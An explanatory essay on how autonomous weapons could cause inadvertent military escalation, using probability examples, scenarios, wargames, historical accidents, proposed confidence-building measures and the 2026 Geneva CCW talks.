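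If there is a 60% chance that the government blames its rival, a 50% chance that it then uses force and a 30% chance that nobody stops the exchange, the chance of escalation is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%.

The numbers are invented, but because the risk is the product of the three chances, halving any one of them halves the risk. A measure may therefore help prevent a war even if it doesn't reduce the number of accidents.

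Escalation can also begin when a weapon works correctly. Horowitz and colleagues worry that autonomous weapons could hit a regional command post that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. If the attacker meant to hit the post but didn't know about its nuclear role, the enemy might see the strike as the start of an attempt to disarm it. That would be inadvertent escalation, and proof that the weapon had functioned correctly would make matters worse.

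### Judging whether somebody ordered the attack

The frigate's government knows that a missile hit its ship, but not why the boat fired. Let *d* be the chance that the rival orders an attack in an encounter like this one, and *m* the chance that the boat attacks because of a malfunction. If there are no other explanations, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, puts the probability that the attack was deliberate at

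*d* / (*d* + *m*).

Suppose the government believes its rival would order an attack in 1% of such encounters and the boat would malfunction in 0.1%. In 10,000 encounters, it would expect 100 ordered attacks and 10 malfunctions, so any given attack is about 91% likely to be deliberate. If it instead believes malfunctions happen in 2% of encounters, it would expect 200 of them, and an identical attack is only about 33% likely to be deliberate.

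The chance that an attack was ordered, *d*, depends on politics. When an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the chance that Washington had ordered it was practically zero, so the accident carried no risk of a war between the two countries. The United States accepted Iraq's explanation that its 1987 attack on the USS Stark was a mistake, when Washington was leaning towards Iraq in its war with Iran. When the United States shot down an Iranian airliner a year later, Iran called the attack deliberate. During a crisis *d* might rise to 10%, and an attack by a boat with a 2% malfunction rate would then look 83% likely to be deliberate. Accidents are therefore hardest to recognise during a crisis, when mistaking one for a deliberate attack would do the most harm.

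Hacking is another possible explanation. Horowitz and colleagues describe "catalytic" escalation, in which a third country takes control of one rival's weapon and uses it against the other. They think the third country could hide most easily during intense fighting, when the victim has little time to work out who was responsible. If the victim puts the chance of a hacked attack at 1%, alongside 1% for an order and 2% for a malfunction, the probability that the boat's owner ordered the attack falls to 25%.

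The details of an attack should also affect a government's judgment of whether it was ordered. Suppose 80% of malfunctions produce a single shot, compared with 10% of ordered attacks. If the boat fires once and stops, a government that was 91% sure the attack was ordered should now be about 56% sure. A denial should change its estimate much less, because a guilty rival would usually deny the attack too. If innocent owners deny responsibility 95% of the time and guilty ones 60%, a denial alone lowers the estimate from 91% to only 86%. Opening the boat's records to foreign inspectors would be more persuasive, since a guilty owner would rarely risk it.

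A common-mode failure, in which one shared flaw affects every unit, can look like a coordinated attack. If such a flaw made ten boats fire at the same moment, a victim who overlooked this possibility would mistake a very serious accident for a clearly deliberate attack.

### Overrated weapons and convenient faults

A victim who overestimates a weapon's reliability will mistake its accidents for deliberate attacks. If the boat malfunctions in 2% of encounters but the frigate's government believes the figure is 0.1%, it will be about 91% sure that each attack was deliberate, even though two-thirds of the attacks will be accidents. A navy may encourage this mistake if, to deter attacks, it boasts that its boats are reliable.

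A known fault rate has the opposite drawback, because it makes deliberate attacks easier to pass off as accidents. If everyone accepts that the boats malfunction in 2% of encounters, a government can order an attack, blame the software and expect the victim to consider an accident twice as likely as an order. The excuse becomes less believable with repeated use. Once ordered attacks outnumber malfunctions, an attack is more likely than not to be deliberate, and a victim who keeps count should notice that the boats are attacking in more than 4% of encounters. But that could take many incidents, so the excuse could still work for a government that wants to sink only one ship.

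Whether the victim should retaliate also depends on how harmful it considers each possible mistake. Suppose it considers retaliating for an accident four times as harmful as leaving a deliberate attack unanswered. It should then retaliate only if it is more than 80% sure that the attack was deliberate. The government that began 91% sure would retaliate after only a denial, which would leave it 86% sure, but not if the boat had fired once and stopped, which would leave it 56% sure.

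### Five imagined crises

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) wrote five scenarios about how autonomous weapons might affect the United States in a crisis. He based them on real crises and on weapons that armed forces had already fielded or built as prototypes.

| Crisis | What Leys expects |
|---|---|
| A Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians, and Russia suggests that its targeting system malfunctioned. | The United States can cite the possible malfunction as a reason not to attack Russia on Turkey's behalf. |
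| An American autonomous aircraft rams a Chinese drone that has flown too close to a crewed fighter. | Both sides are less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died, but they send more uncrewed patrols. |
| Congress wants robotic sentries to replace American soldiers in South Korea. | South Korea may doubt that the United States would go to war over destroyed robots. |
| A dictatorship threatens refugees, and the American public demands air strikes. | With no pilots at risk, the president can more easily threaten force and use it. |
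| An American autonomous aircraft fires first at a Chinese radar, and a war begins. | Submersibles that nobody can recall break the ceasefire. |

In the Turkish scenario, doubt about the cause helps keep the peace. Leys writes, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." In the last scenario, the aircraft and the radar destroy each other along with the records that might have explained the first shot, and each government accuses the other of starting the war. So doubt doesn't determine the outcome by itself. The United States has little wish to fight Russia over the Turkish jet and welcomes an excuse not to, whereas the two governments in the last scenario were already close to war. Leys also accepts that leaders may retaliate for an accident to show that nobody can attack them without consequences.

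The war in the last scenario also shows how autonomous weapons can leave a country unable to stop its own attacks. Before losing its communications satellites, the United States sends a few stealthy submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet. The two sides agree on a ceasefire two weeks later, but the submersibles can't receive the news, and one sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they can't call off the others, and China ends the negotiations. A ten-day limit on the submersibles' permission to attack would have prevented this, but it would also have made them useless in a longer war.

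Horowitz and colleagues find a similar problem in the Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo. At its reported top speed, it would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York. If Russia could not recall it, the torpedo could still be on its way to attack after Russia and the United States had agreed to stop fighting.

Scenarios like these can show planners an overlooked way for a crisis to go wrong, but they are not evidence that it is likely, because the author decides what happens next.

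### What wargames add

Players make the decisions in a wargame, so the result can surprise its designers. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame about autonomous weapons run by the American research organisation RAND. Players represented China, the United States and American allies in a confrontation in East Asia, and could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

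Speed led to inadvertent escalation in the game when machines that players had set to respond automatically used force in a situation where the players would have held back. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve, much as Schelling's driver throws away the steering wheel. Wong and colleagues suggested that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones.

A setting works as a signal only if the opponent notices and understands it. Sacks points out that the United States and China have no established conventions for signalling with autonomous weapons. He also explains that machines might respond badly to signals from people because designers often program them to decide quickly and exploit openings. A machine may therefore attack when an opponent pauses, whereas a person would be reluctant to upset the status quo.

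RAND's game is good evidence that automatic responses can cause escalation that nobody wants, but weak evidence of how often they do. One escalation in one game is compatible with a true rate of anywhere between about 3% and 100%. The players also knew that nobody would die, and the designers had to decide in advance how the imaginary machines would behave. To learn whether autonomy was the cause, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with autonomous forces in some games and crewed forces in others.

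Political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used a design of this kind in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Groups of national security professionals played through similar crises in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint. He then checked the result with a survey experiment and historical cases. Changing one feature at a time gives much better evidence of cause than a single game does, although small groups of players can still differ by chance.

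Real incidents fit his finding. Leys contrasts the outcry in the United States when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the deaths it would cause were disproportionate to the loss of a drone.

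In these cases the victim loses only a machine, so they offer no reassurance about the frigate, where sailors died and left families behind whether or not a person fired the missile. Lin-Greenberg's drones also had human pilots on the ground, so his players had no reason to wonder whether a malfunction had caused the incident. Governments may also take more risks when they stand to lose only machines. Leys expects crises over disputed territory to become more frequent but less dangerous, so the total risk could rise or fall. If the number of incidents triples and the chance that each one escalates halves, the overall risk rises by about half.

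### The Cuban Missile Crisis with autonomous ships

In *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz imagines the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 with autonomous ships enforcing the American blockade instead of crewed ones. The scenario is useful because historians know a great deal about how the real crisis nearly went wrong.

Autonomous ships might have made President Kennedy's threat more convincing if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that they would act without further orders. But Kennedy wanted to be able to change his mind. On 25 October he let a Soviet tanker through the blockade without a search, which gave Khrushchev more time to think. An autonomous ship following a fixed rule would have attacked the tanker, unless its programmers had foreseen the case or someone had contacted the ship in time to overrule it.

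Two days later, without permission from Moscow, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Several of Kennedy's advisers took this for a deliberate escalation, and they had already planned to bomb the site responsible if a U-2 was shot down. Kennedy decided to wait, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day. If the Americans had automated their plan, they might have bombed the site before anyone could ask who had ordered the attack.

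That same day, American ships dropped small depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. According to an article from the University of Pennsylvania, the captain wanted to reply with a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a naval officer on board, vetoed it. Autonomous American ships would probably have made little difference, because the human crews were dropping the charges as instructed and the danger came from how the Soviet captain understood them.

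An autonomous submarine would have had neither Arkhipov nor a frightened captain aboard. It would have been safer than that captain if its software had no authority to use the torpedo, and far more dangerous than the crew if its software had been instructed to fire in response to any depth charge. The effect of autonomy in a crisis depends on which decision the machine takes over and what its programmers have told it to do in situations they didn't foresee.

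### Accidents that did not start wars

Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident. They observe that military accidents have often raised tensions without causing escalation, though they accept that states have sometimes escalated conflicts unintentionally in other ways. They cite Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), which argued that countries almost never start wars because they fear an imminent attack. If Reiter is right, governments rarely start wars out of fear after a single alarming incident, contrary to the common view.

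The explosion that destroyed the American battleship Maine in Havana harbour in February 1898 seems to have been an accident that the victim mistook for an attack. A US Navy inquiry blamed a mine, many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war about two months later. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship. The war had other causes, above all the fighting over Cuban independence, so the explosion may have only hastened it.

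Even a long record of accidents without war doesn't rule out some risk. If historians could list 100 serious accidents between rivals, none of which had led to war, the 95% upper bound on the risk of war, calculated as for weapons tests, would be 3% per accident. That is reassuring only if accidents are rare. If autonomous weapons caused 20 a year, a 3% risk would mean a war every 20 months on average. The real risk per accident may be far lower, but 100 accidents are too few to show that.

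In the accidents on record, people also usually had time to think. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported, with the "highest" confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50 and reported a malfunction. After the United States shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, both governments had weeks to respond. Iran called the attack deliberate, but about two weeks later it accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq, which the United States favoured. A country can thus be convinced that an attack was intentional and still decide to stop fighting because its losses would be too great.

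These stories may exaggerate how much depended on one person. Petrov's job was to report an attack, not to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have noticed the mistake. People tend to remember the officer who said no and forget the procedures that would have stopped the error an hour later. But those procedures also relied on people and time.

An autonomous weapon doesn't necessarily remove this restraint. If a boat attacks a frigate by mistake but the frigate's government decides how to respond, the situation after the first shot is much like that in earlier accidents, so the record of those accidents is a fair guide to whether the attack will escalate. That record is a poor guide if the frigate's defences retaliate automatically, as in the exchanges between machines that Altmann and Sauer warn about.

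Speed can also affect decisions that people still make. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a government might escalate early if it fears losing a fast war before it has time to think. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that people under time pressure rely more on intuition than on deliberation. But AI might also give leaders more time, for example by sorting sensor data quickly enough to show that no wider attack is coming.

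Uncertainty about the weapons could also help prevent escalation. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that consider automation unreliable to take fewer risks in a crisis, and governments that overrate it to take risks they don't understand. The Bayes example also suggests that doubt is useful, because a government that expects a rival's boats to malfunction is more careful about approaching them and readier to believe that an attack was an accident. Confidence in the weapons is therefore more dangerous than doubt both before and after an attack, unless the rival has learned to use malfunctions as an excuse.

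### Measures at each step

Some confidence-building measures are meant to prevent the first shot. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It required captains to keep clear of each other and banned simulated attacks, and the two navies met every year to discuss incidents. Similar rules could suit autonomous boats, because programmers can build in a minimum distance or a ban on pointing targeting radars at foreign ships. The boats won't break these rules out of bravado, though they may do so by mistake, for instance if their software fails to recognise a warship.

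As a simpler measure, navies could agree to mark uncrewed vessels with a distinctive light or radio signal, so that a captain who meets one knows not to expect a human reaction to a warning shot. The captain would also know that sinking the vessel would kill nobody, which might lower the stakes or tempt the captain to sink it. The mark is unlikely to show whether the vessel is in autonomous mode, and few navies would want their vessels to reveal their positions in wartime.

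The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy also works mainly before an accident. It is a voluntary set of principles on matters such as testing and training, and it asks states to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that sixty countries have endorsed it. States that followed it would have fewer accidents and a better chance of stopping one. But outsiders can't easily check whether a state has kept a promise to test a weapon thoroughly, and neither Russia nor China was among the first countries to endorse the declaration.

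Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement is the most promising way to improve the victim's judgement, because no other measure here could change it as much before an accident happens. Modelled on the 1972 agreement, it would give states a forum for sharing information about deployed military systems that use machine learning. Horowitz thinks it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. In the Bayes example, learning that the boats malfunction in 2% of encounters rather than 0.1% would reduce the frigate government's suspicion from 91% to 33%.

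The information would have to be credible, and an owner might exaggerate its boats' faults so that it could later blame them for an attack it had ordered. To discourage this, the agreement could require the owner to pay compensation, withdraw the same type of boat from the area and share its records after any attack, whatever the cause. These terms would deprive an owner that had ordered the attack of much of what it hoped to gain, and would be unpleasant but bearable for an innocent one. However, navies may refuse to share the records because an enemy could use them to deceive the software.

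A hotline can help after an accidental attack. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 because messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A denial by telephone is weak evidence that an attack was unintended, but the caller can also promise to withdraw the other boats, and the victim can then watch whether they leave. This takes at least several minutes, so it would help little if both sides' weapons retaliate within seconds. It also would not help with Leys's submersibles, because the American officials on the line could not have recalled them.

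An automatic response therefore undermines nearly all the later measures. A navy could keep automatic defence against incoming missiles but require a person to approve any attack on the vessel that launched them. Defensive guns could still fire within the few seconds available, and there would be time for a call before any counterattack. The delay would also let the attacking vessel fire again, which is a real danger to a ship that can't survive many more missiles.

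Rivals can sometimes agree on a limit of this kind. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. This was easier to agree on than a limit on autonomous patrol boats would be, because neither government wanted a computer to start a nuclear war, but both see military advantages in autonomous conventional weapons.

### The Geneva talks

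States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reported that the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

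The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), who favours binding rules, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. On the last night, by about two on Saturday morning, it had become a proposal to negotiate an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by about half past three both had been removed.

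Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, though Jurist describes them as either supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law covers the weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

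Reactions to the compromise differed just as widely. According to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward", while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Both views have some basis, because the experts must now produce a text by a deadline rather than just keep talking, but any party can still prevent that text from becoming law.

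The campaign for a treaty mainly aims to protect civilians and keep people responsible for killing, so even a strong protocol might do little about a misunderstanding between two navies. A rule that a person must be able to stop a weapon would also help with escalation, because a hotline call is useful only if someone can then stop the weapon. States would struggle to verify from outside that others were following such a rule, which is one reason opponents can present voluntary norms as more realistic. But voluntary norms are also hard to verify, and governments can abandon them with less political damage.

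An agreement on incidents does not need the consent of 128 states. The 1972 agreement had two parties, and their navies could settle practical details without first defining an autonomous weapon or deciding whether to ban it. Løvold concludes that countries serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Such a treaty could begin without Russia and the United States, but both would have to take part from the start in any agreement to prevent misreadings between their boats.
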